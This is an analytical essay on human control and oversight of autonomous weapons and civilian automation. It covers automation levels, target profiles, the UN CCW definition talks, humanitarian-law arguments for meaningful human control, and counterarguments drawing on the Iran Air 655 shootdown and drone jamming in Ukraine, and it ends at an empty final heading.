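# Human control and oversight of autonomous military and civilian systems

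## What autonomy is and where people fit in

After a person switches it on, an autonomous system carries out its task without further human intervention. Warships have carried autonomous guns since 1980. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, some drones steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and software agents write and run code for hours between human instructions. Human control and oversight covers everything people do to stay in charge of such systems: setting the task, watching the work, stopping it, and answering for the result. Engineers, soldiers, lawyers and diplomats have worked on the problem mostly separately, and they often use the same words for different things.

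### Functions, stages and levels

It is more useful to ask which jobs a machine does alone than to treat autonomy as a property of the whole machine, as people do when they speak of "self-driving cars" and "autonomous weapons". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, takes this approach, defining automation as a device independently performing a function that a person used to carry out. An airliner's autopilot, for example, holds altitude without help while the crew decide whether to divert around a storm.

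*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the usual way to break a task into functions. It divides the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer can automate one heavily and leave the next to a person.

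For the deciding stage, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale based on work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 4 it suggests one course of action, at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At step 10 it acts and ignores the person. They wanted designers to choose a level mainly by its effects on the human operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They reasoned that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

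The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed and more than twenty other states have since adopted. Its radar detects an object near the ship (acquiring), and a computer works out the object's speed and course and tests whether it threatens the ship (analysing). If the object meets the criteria, the computer commits the gun to it (deciding), and the gun fires (acting). Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the entire cycle, from searching for a target to checking whether it has been destroyed, runs without operator input. People set the criteria, switch the gun to automatic and can order it to hold fire. In another mode, which uses the same gun and radar, the computer still searches and tracks, but a sailor decides whether to fire.

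A robotaxi's cameras, radar and laser scanners record the street (acquiring). Software labels the shapes as a cyclist, a van or a child near the kerb, and predicts where each will be a few seconds later (analysing). It picks a path and a speed (deciding), then steers and brakes (acting). The passenger chose the destination and can ask the car to pull over. Staff in a remote centre may answer a question when the car gets stuck at a confusing road closure, but nobody approves each use of the brakes. An ordinary car with a collision warning automates only the acquiring and analysing, and leaves the driver to brake.

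The two machines have the same structure, but uncertainty has different consequences for each. A robotaxi whose software cannot interpret a scene can usually slow down and stop. A ship's gun has no such neutral option when what appears to be a missile is a few seconds away, since holding fire may lose the ship and firing may bring down a friendly aircraft. Civilian results therefore don't automatically apply to weapons, but they are still relevant. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has drawn on them. ICRC (2019) pointed out that industry standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for supervision, shutdown or safe failure, predictability, and where the machines may operate.

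### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, analysing, deciding and acting, repeated for as long as the system runs. A person is in the loop if the machine must wait for approval before each action. A person on the loop can watch the machine and stop it, but it carries on if they do nothing. A person out of the loop can do neither in time. On the ten-step scale, step 5 puts the person in the loop and step 6 puts them roughly on it.

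Supervision depends on having enough time to intervene. A supervisor with a stop button but only two seconds to understand the screen is on the loop according to the manual, but may well be out of it in practice.

For road vehicles most people use the levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sort driving automation by how much work remains for the driver:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
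- Level 1: the car helps with either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the car handles both, and the driver must watch the road the whole time.
- Level 3: the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver may look away but must take over on request.
- Level 4: the car drives itself within a set area or set conditions, and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong, without needing anyone to take over.
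- Level 5: the car drives itself anywhere a person could.

A level 2 driver is on the loop. Level 3 is more difficult because the driver is out of the loop until the car alerts them to take over, possibly when doing so is hardest. Driverless taxis are at level 4. A higher level means less work for the driver, but not necessarily safer driving.

### Remote-controlled, decision-support and autonomous weapons

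News reports often confuse remote-controlled weapons, weapons with some autonomous functions, and autonomous weapons. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, is remote-controlled. A crew in a ground station looks through its cameras and releases its missiles. The aircraft may hold its own course, but that doesn't make it an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already picked.

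A decision-support system makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. One such system in use is Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures and gives human analysts footage with objects already marked and classified. According to Sari, at least one layer of human decision stands between the output of such a system and any physical effect. Sometimes the analyst's decision is open, and sometimes it involves little more than confirming what the software has proposed. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that some participants in the debate want the UN talks on autonomous weapons to cover these systems too, because they raise similar legal and ethical concerns.

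Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies or selects targets and engages them without human intervention. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area until its sensor detects a type of radar signal stored in its memory, then dives on the source. Such weapons do not need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

Leaving mines aside, armed forces are fairly restrained in how they use autonomous weapons today. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC is worried because armed forces are becoming less restrained.

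People also make many decisions before a weapon is launched. In NATO's targeting procedure, as Sari describes it, political leaders first decide which kinds of target may be attacked. Staff then locate possible targets, build a file on each, check the intelligence and the law, rank the remaining targets and approve a final list. The attacking unit must positively identify the target before it fires. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only some of the tasks near the end of this process, such as matching an object against a description. Saying that "the machine selects the target" is therefore imprecise, because usually a person has chosen a category and the machine finds members of it.

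### Target profiles

A target profile is the stored description that the machine compares with its sensor data. The clearest account is in *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. Moyes contrasts autonomous weapons with rifles, artillery shells and ordinary bombs, which a person uses to apply force to a "where and when" by judging where the target is and firing at that spot. With an autonomous weapon, the person applies force to a "what". A processor compares the sensor data with the profile, and the weapon releases force wherever and whenever they match.

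Profiles can be very crude. A typical anti-personnel mine has a spring that gives way under more than about 10 kg, so a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kg. Its profile is narrower because fewer things are that heavy, but a loaded truck still fits it as well as a tank does. Other weapons use heat and shape, the sound of a ship, or a radar signature. The profile never exactly matches what the commander wants to hit. The weapon passes over real targets if the profile is too narrow and strikes things nobody meant to strike if it is too broad. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander may intend it for armoured vehicles, but on a road with mixed traffic every civilian car also fits the profile.

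The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Part of the weapon's purpose is to let a force attack targets that it cannot locate in advance or that appear too fast for anyone to aim at. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the target. A warship is a military object by nature and will still be one an hour later. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus has the same shape and gives off the same heat on both trips, so a target profile based on those features cannot detect the change.

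### The definition in the UN talks

No one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The closest thing to an agreed text comes from a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its talks have so far produced no binding rules (Foulkes, *Killer robots*, 2026). The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" and do so "without intervention by a human operator".

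The experts adopted a somewhat different text by consensus on 4 September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It also adds the condition that this happens "in a way that results in loss of life". The core is unchanged, but three of the differences could matter.

The chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read the reference to loss of life more broadly than its wording seems to suggest, in a session before the adoption that the United Nations transcribed. On his reading, the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and what the system was designed for is irrelevant. A weapon able to kill would therefore count even if it were only used against empty radar vans.

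The phrase "operating together" replaced the requirement of functional integration. The chair thought the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the EJIL: Talk! international law blog. A weapon needs its functionally integrated components to work, whereas in a modern network almost any sensor might feed data to almost any weapon. Read literally, the new wording could make a surveillance device part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute.

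Under the December draft, a system still counted as autonomous if an operator had set the parameters of the target. The September text keeps that idea but makes it more precise by distinguishing such parameters from a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation. The definition therefore applies to a weapon sent to find any tank in a valley, because the weapon selects the target, but not to one sent against a particular column of tanks that those people have chosen.

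### Three rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Three of its rules come up often.

The principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one.

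Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. It depends on what the attacker expects beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

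All three assume that somebody knows what the target is, but when a weapon uses a target profile, people may not know until it strikes. The ICRC says commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. They can only do this if they keep the area small and the time short. Sari thinks this cannot fully satisfy the duty to verify, because that duty applies to the particular person or object under attack. It cannot be met until something has identified that person or object, and by then the weapon has already been launched. If Sari is right, part of the checking has to happen after launch, and people and machines have to share it somehow.

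### The dispute

Governments that want opposite rules for autonomous weapons still express support for human control. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026 for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate said that humans must always remain in control of these weapons and called for a binding protocol. The Russian delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said that each state should decide what form it takes, that there was no case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Governments disagree about what control consists of, who should define it, and whether a human decision close to the moment of action makes the outcome better or worse. There are similar disagreements about civilian systems, such as whether a car needs an attentive driver or a software agent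 needs a person to approve each step.

People disagree about how to control autonomous weapons. Some think the law should require "meaningful human control" over the use of force and ban weapons that make it impossible. Others argue that more autonomy can reduce harm, because people under stress make terrible mistakes and a good enough machine would make fewer. A third group thinks control should come from design, testing and the chain of command rather than from a person's final approval.

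## The case for requiring human control by law

The best-known supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are the ICRC, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that Human Rights Watch has coordinated. According to the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard, the coalition wants a treaty that keeps meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibits weapons that operate without it. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the aim as prohibiting the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and restricting the rest, so the treaty would not ban every weapon that picks its own target.

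Supporters argue that the law of war requires a person who can foresee what a weapon will do, that killing people because they match a profile violates their dignity, and that autonomous weapons will spread to users who are worse than armies. They also argue that without human control, nobody could fairly be held responsible for the harm.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less clear. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be legal provided the system properly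 assessed distinction and proportionality.

Article 36 replied in April 2013 that somebody always sets the parameters of a mission, so "human control" had to mean more than that. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". This would require the people planning an attack to have enough information about the area, the likely effects, and why something has been suggested as a target. A person would have to start the attack by a deliberate act, and those who planned and started it would have to be accountable for the outcome.

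The word "meaningful" rules out control in name only, where a person is in the loop but controls very little. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats, gives the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information.

The words "individual attacks" are just as important. Under humanitarian law, a commander has to judge each attack, which can include several targets. Article 36 (2016) argued that a machine should not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Otherwise, armies could gradually broaden what counts as an attack until one approval covered a whole operation, and a commander could find the operation lawful overall even though some strikes within it were not.

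The phrase spread quickly. By November 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) was telling governments in Geneva that there should always be meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". Many people who used the phrase dropped its reference to individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that this left it unclear whether people had to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) thought the vagueness was useful because it let diplomats discuss control without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. They also thought much work remained to establish what would make control meaningful. Human Rights Watch now cares less about the wording and has told the Geneva talks that it would accept "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead.

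### What control involves

By 2016 Article 36 had a list of four elements:

- The technology is predictable and reliable, its users can understand how it works, and it fails safely.
- The users have accurate information about the result they want, the place where the weapon will operate, and the weapon itself, including what else might fit its target profile.
- A person makes a judgement and acts on it while that information is still good, and can intervene later if the weapon runs for a long time.
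- People are accountable for the outcome. This includes those who produce and maintain the weapon as well as the commander who uses it.

Human control over a weapon depends heavily on how large an area it searches and for how long. Article 36's 2013 memo uses the example of artillery shells with sensors, such as the SMArt 155. A commander chooses an area shortly before firing, and the shell searches it for something like the heat of an engine and strikes the first object that matches. That object could be a tractor or a school bus instead of an armoured vehicle. But if the area is small and the search is short, the commander can be expected to know whether there is a school bus in the area.

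If engineers put the same sensor on a drone that circles over a whole district all day, the commander knows far less about what the drone will meet, even though the software hasn't changed. Article 36 states as a general rule that a larger area or a longer time means less control when the surroundings are equally complex. A wide stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small but more complex piece of land.

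Supporters have since added limits on the types of target and the number of strikes. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* also calls for a clear duty on users to understand the weapon and its potential effects where they use it.

All of these elements come in degrees, and Article 36 accepted that its list did not settle how much control is enough. A commander who wants to send a drone over ten square kilometres for two hours cannot tell from the list whether that is acceptable.

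### The legal argument

The legal argument applies the proportionality rule to weapons whose users don't know exactly what they will strike. It has three steps:

1. The expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage both depend on the particular target, place and moment.
2. The law gives the task of comparing them to people, namely "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
3. The users of an autonomous weapon can therefore make the comparison only by considering every strike it might make, which is feasible only if there are few possibilities.

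A weapon searching a valley for tanks might find one advancing along an empty road and another broken down beside a block of flats, far from the fighting. Both fit the target profile equally well, but destroying the first might stop an assault, while destroying the second might kill a family for almost no military gain. The ICRC notes that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. It does accept that commanders may weigh some strikes together, for example when several loitering weapons attack radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system.

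Article 36 thinks it is confused to ask whether the weapon could make the comparison itself, because machines don't apply legal rules. A weapon may react to heat patterns common in armoured vehicles, and the commander may take that into account, but the legal judgement is still the commander's.

In 2013 the British government said that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. If the law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can foresee, a treaty would seem to add nothing. The ICRC agrees that rigorous legal reviews of new weapons should already produce many of the limits it wants. But governments disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules, and the ICRC thinks a treaty would create a common understanding. This is reasonable, although governments that disagree about the present law may disagree just as much about a treaty.

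A harder objection is that the law has never required perfect foresight. Gunners who shell a crossroads don't know exactly who will be there when the shells land. The ICRC itself asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty", and for commanders to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The legal argument therefore supports limits on area and time, but it does not show that a person must choose each target.

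It also allows technical safeguards, such as a sensor that cancels a strike if it detects civilians. In the ICRC's view, such features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions. If another available weapon would let a person intervene and prevent civilian harm, the commander may have to use that one.

### The dignity argument

The dignity argument would apply even if autonomous weapons never made a mistake, so better sensors cannot answer it. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) describes reducing people to objects for a weapon to sense as "an affront to human dignity". The argument is roughly that killing takes everything from a person, so whoever does it owes them at least some thought about whether they should die. When a weapon fires because a shape or a heat pattern fits its profile, nobody has thought about that person. On this view,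 that wrongs even an enemy soldier who could lawfully have been shot.

Article 36 also worries that data reflecting racism or sexism could lead a weapon to harm some groups more than others, and it does not trust engineers to find and remove enough of the bias. This argument is about error, so it would weaken if the data improved.

The obvious objection is that people killed with ordinary weapons are treated with no more dignity. A missile fired at a barracks kills people whom nobody has considered individually. A frightened conscript who shoots at a uniform is also matching a person to a profile, and may not think about the victim at all. The law allows both. The Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for humanitarian law and human rights, concluded that there is scope to use autonomous weapons lawfully where humanitarian law permits force against people by category.

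Supporters can answer that a person decided to attack that barracks, and that the conscript can hold fire after seeing a man drop his rifle. This answer is stronger for the conscript than for the missile, because an officer who fires at a barracks forty kilometres away may know nothing about the individuals inside and has no chance to show any of them mercy.

Vehicles are also a problem for the argument. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on tanks, even though the crew of a tank may die because their tank fits a profile. If it is wrong to kill people by profile, it's hard to see why it is acceptable when they are inside a tank.

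The dignity argument is more convincing for police work. Human rights law requires police to have a reason to use force against the particular person, and the Geneva Academy finds the scope for autonomous weapons in policing "extremely limited".

The ICRC has a more practical argument against using these weapons on people in war. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are protected, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. There is no single agreed way to surrender, and some states treat a white flag as surrender while others treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle might look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. An army that used these weapons in swarms could kill many people who were already out of the fight, which may amount to the war crime of giving no quarter. The argument would be weaker, however, if machines could reliably recognise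 surrender and injury.

### What the public thinks

Supporters also appeal to public conscience. The Martens Clause, an old provision of humanitarian law, confirms that the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" continue to protect people. The ICRC fears that unlimited use of autonomous weapons would undermine both. In 2013 Article 36 cited a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55% opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops.

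A much larger survey gives a more mixed picture. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

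The average scores in four of the countries were:

| | Analysing satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Autonomous lethal defence system | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |

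The autonomous lethal system had the least support in all nine countries, but its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People in these four countries agreed strongly with the principle but gave a middling score to a system that violates it.

The wording may explain part of this, since people tend to agree with general moral statements and the autonomous system was defensive. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to matter more for an offensive weapon. In the four countries, roughly a quarter to a third of respondents did not rate the autonomous system.

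Jungherr and colleagues also measured how attitudes were associated with support for military AI, using standardised coefficients, where 0 means no association and values further from 0 mean stronger ones. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support across all six uses (-0.02). Its association with support for the autonomous lethal system was clearer (-0.17), but even there the belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor (0.74).

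The survey covered only internet users and left out some countries, including Ukraine, Russia and Israel. It is good evidence that people are more uneasy about autonomous killing than about other military uses of AI, but weak evidence that public conscience condemns autonomous killing outright.

### The spread of autonomous weapons

The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to spread, including to armed groups and criminal organisations, even if a well-run army uses them only at sea, under supervision and with lawyers available. The new owners may be less careful than that army.

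Police use of autonomous weapons is another concern, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) treats it as likely. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC thinks autonomous weapons that target people would probably be incompatible with that standard. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) lists the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy among those at risk.

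There isn't much direct evidence yet. Human Rights Watch (2025) pointed to Libya, where the UN reported that loitering munitions had hunted down fighters, and to Burkina Faso and Ethiopia, where armed drones had killed civilians. These cases show the spread of drones but not of autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch said at the time that humans were still making the final decisions on specific attacks.

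Critics can reply that criminals don't obey treaties, so a ban might disarm only the governments that keep their promises. The ICRC concedes that some military powers are reluctant to give up landmines before their potential adversaries do. But it also points out that mine casualties have fallen greatly since most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Article 36 expects the stigma of a ban to restrain even governments that don't join.

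The ICRC's preferred precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to before armies had fielded the weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a blinding laser is a separate device, whereas engineers can add autonomy to an existing drone. Autonomous weapons also already exist, according to the ICRC, though governments could still act early against those designed to target people. Such a ban would probably do more to stop companies from mass-producing these weapons than to stop a skilled group from assembling a few.

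### The ICRC's two-tier proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty with two tiers: prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on all the others.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposal would prohibit unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its examples include some swarms and weapons that use machine learning, especially if their behaviour can change after activation. The ICRC compares using them to firing blind. The scope of the ban would depend on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. Image-recognition software that stays fixed after testing is a very different case from software that keeps learning during an attack, although both use machine learning.

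It would also prohibit weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording that covers any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. This wording closely follows the ban on anti-personnel mines. Governments restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. In 1997 most of them banned mines that a person sets off, but anti-vehicle mines stayed legal. The analogy has limits, because a mine can lie in the ground for years, while a drone soon runs out of power.

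Every other autonomous weapon would have to meet these conditions:

- It attacks only objects that are military by nature.
- Its users limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes.
- They use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person supervises it and can switch it off in time. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

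The condition about targets follows from how the law defines a military objective. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A tank contributes by its nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are staying there. The hill, bridge and hotel can become civilian objects again when the situation changes.

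The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. If the soldiers get off after a commander has activated an autonomous weapon, the bus is no longer a lawful target, but the weapon may strike it anyway. Tanks, warships and radars are easier to recognise, and their status is much more stable. According to the ICRC, a weapon that targets utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers could easily hit similar trucks carrying families away from the fighting.

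This condition would have a military drawback. Commanders could use autonomous weapons against an enemy with tanks but not against one that moved in pickup trucks. They could still attack the trucks with other weapons, including a drone that follows a truck by itself after a person has picked out the truck, which the ICRC doesn't count as an autonomous weapon. But if jamming cut the link before anyone had picked a truck, the drone would not be allowed to choose one itself.

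## The case that more autonomy can mean less harm

Some roboticists, governments and military writers oppose a legal requirement of human control because they think it could lead to more deaths. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known version of this argument. The United States has presented a version based more on law at the Geneva talks. Opponents of the requirement also make a practical argument based on jamming in the war in Ukraine.

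### Arkin's argument

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He expects robots to be ethically imperfect but to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. If they did, fewer civilians would die, although robots would still sometimes kill the wrong people.

Much of his evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with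 high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

Arkin gives several reasons why a robot might do better:

- It doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who sees someone reach into a coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A commander can let a robot wait, and accept its loss if the person turns out to be armed.
- Engineers can build it without fear, anger or a desire for revenge.
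- It can combine information from more sensors and sources than a person could absorb in the time available.
- It need not ignore evidence that contradicts its first classification of a target, as people under stress often do.
- It could record what everyone on the battlefield does and report crimes, which might discourage soldiers from committing them.

Arkin also wanted machines to have an "ethical governor," a software module that contains the law of war and the rules of engagement for a particular mission. It checks each proposed use of force and blocks any that would break those rules.

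The self-protection argument is persuasive, but it mainly supports taking people out of danger. A pilot who controls a drone from another continent doesn't need to shoot first either, and still decides whether to fire. Arkin answers that remote control leaves the other human failings in place. He cites abuses involving human-operated Predator and Reaper drones, and worries that distance makes killing feel less real.

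### Iran Air Flight 655

Arkin's example of people ignoring contrary evidence is the destruction of an Iranian airliner. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

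The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers able to track many aircraft and ships at once. Aegis recorded its own data, so investigators could compare what the system had shown with what the crew had reported. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives these differences:

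| | What the ship's tapes show | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly |
| Identification signal | The code that the airport's tower had assigned to the flight | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Course | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide | Leaving the corridor to attack |

The mistake about the signal began when a sailor briefly picked up the military code. The sailor's equipment was still set to the area around the airport, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, but the crew kept treating the airliner as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight.

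The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The sailor who reported that the aircraft was descending had a console that would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him, and the large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. The captain was busy with the gunboats and had less than a minute for the final decision. Medical experts who helped the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe.

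Arkin argues that a machine does not have to make this kind of error. The sensor data were correct, and software could have read the altitude directly instead of relying on a frightened person to report it.

Those who distrust autonomous weapons can draw different lessons from the same seven minutes. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so somebody had to judge what the contact was. The airliner had come from a military airfield, was heading towards the ship and had not answered the ship's warnings. Software with orders to defend the ship against such a contact might also have fired, even with only these accurate facts. Arkin's point about self-protection doesn't apply here, because a machine that defends a crewed ship can't accept the loss of the ship.

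The computers may also have caused part of the confusion. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about the contact by its original track number, 4474. By then Aegis had given the airliner another number and reassigned 4474 to an American navy jet, which was descending. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines this swap as one possible explanation for the mistaken reports that the airliner was descending.

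Meanwhile, the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. He saw that it was climbing and emitting none of an F-14's electronic signals. But he assumed that the Vincennes had better information because it had Aegis, and didn't pass on his assessment.

The inquiry's reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. The head of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it would have settled the question. The chairman did want the Navy to consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. That would have shown the captain the correct information and left the decision to him. The case is good evidence that people misread accurate data under stress, but it supports better displays more than it supports autonomous firing.

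### Jamming in Ukraine

The military argument for autonomy is simpler. A remote-controlled weapon needs a link to its operator, and the enemy can cut it.

Ukraine and Russia rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target while watching video from an onboard camera. Jammers flood the radio frequencies that carry the video and the pilot's commands. Armies once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment but now fit them to ordinary vehicles and trenches, so the pilot often loses the link just as the drone gets close. According to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), jamming reportedly brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target.

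Terminal guidance is meant to let a drone finish an attack after losing its radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a drone made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. A pilot flew it towards a car that an employee was driving, selected the car on a screen, and let go of the control stick after a red flash confirmed the lock. The onboard computer then tracked the car's image and steered the drone to it. This system can take over for about the last 500 metres without the radio link.

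The most recent published comparison of hit rates comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It puts the hit rate at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. The rate improves because autonomous navigation removes the need for a constant link or a highly skilled pilot. CSIS also reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day.

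CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviewees know the drones well, but many also make, sell or buy them. Not everyone starts from such a low baseline, either. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate was 30 to 50% for most FPV units and as low as 10% for new pilots, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. The same official predicted about 80% with AI. A commander in Ukraine's National Guard who had tested AI-guided drones described mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press. Terminal guidance seems very likely to help against jamming, but the estimates of how much it helps come from insiders rather than a controlled trial.

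One pilot described the same benefit in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). The pilot said of a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

Armies can also get around jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot stays in control until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable limits the drone's range, but this growth shows that an army under heavy jamming can still keep a person in control for many of its attacks.

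### What the operator still decides

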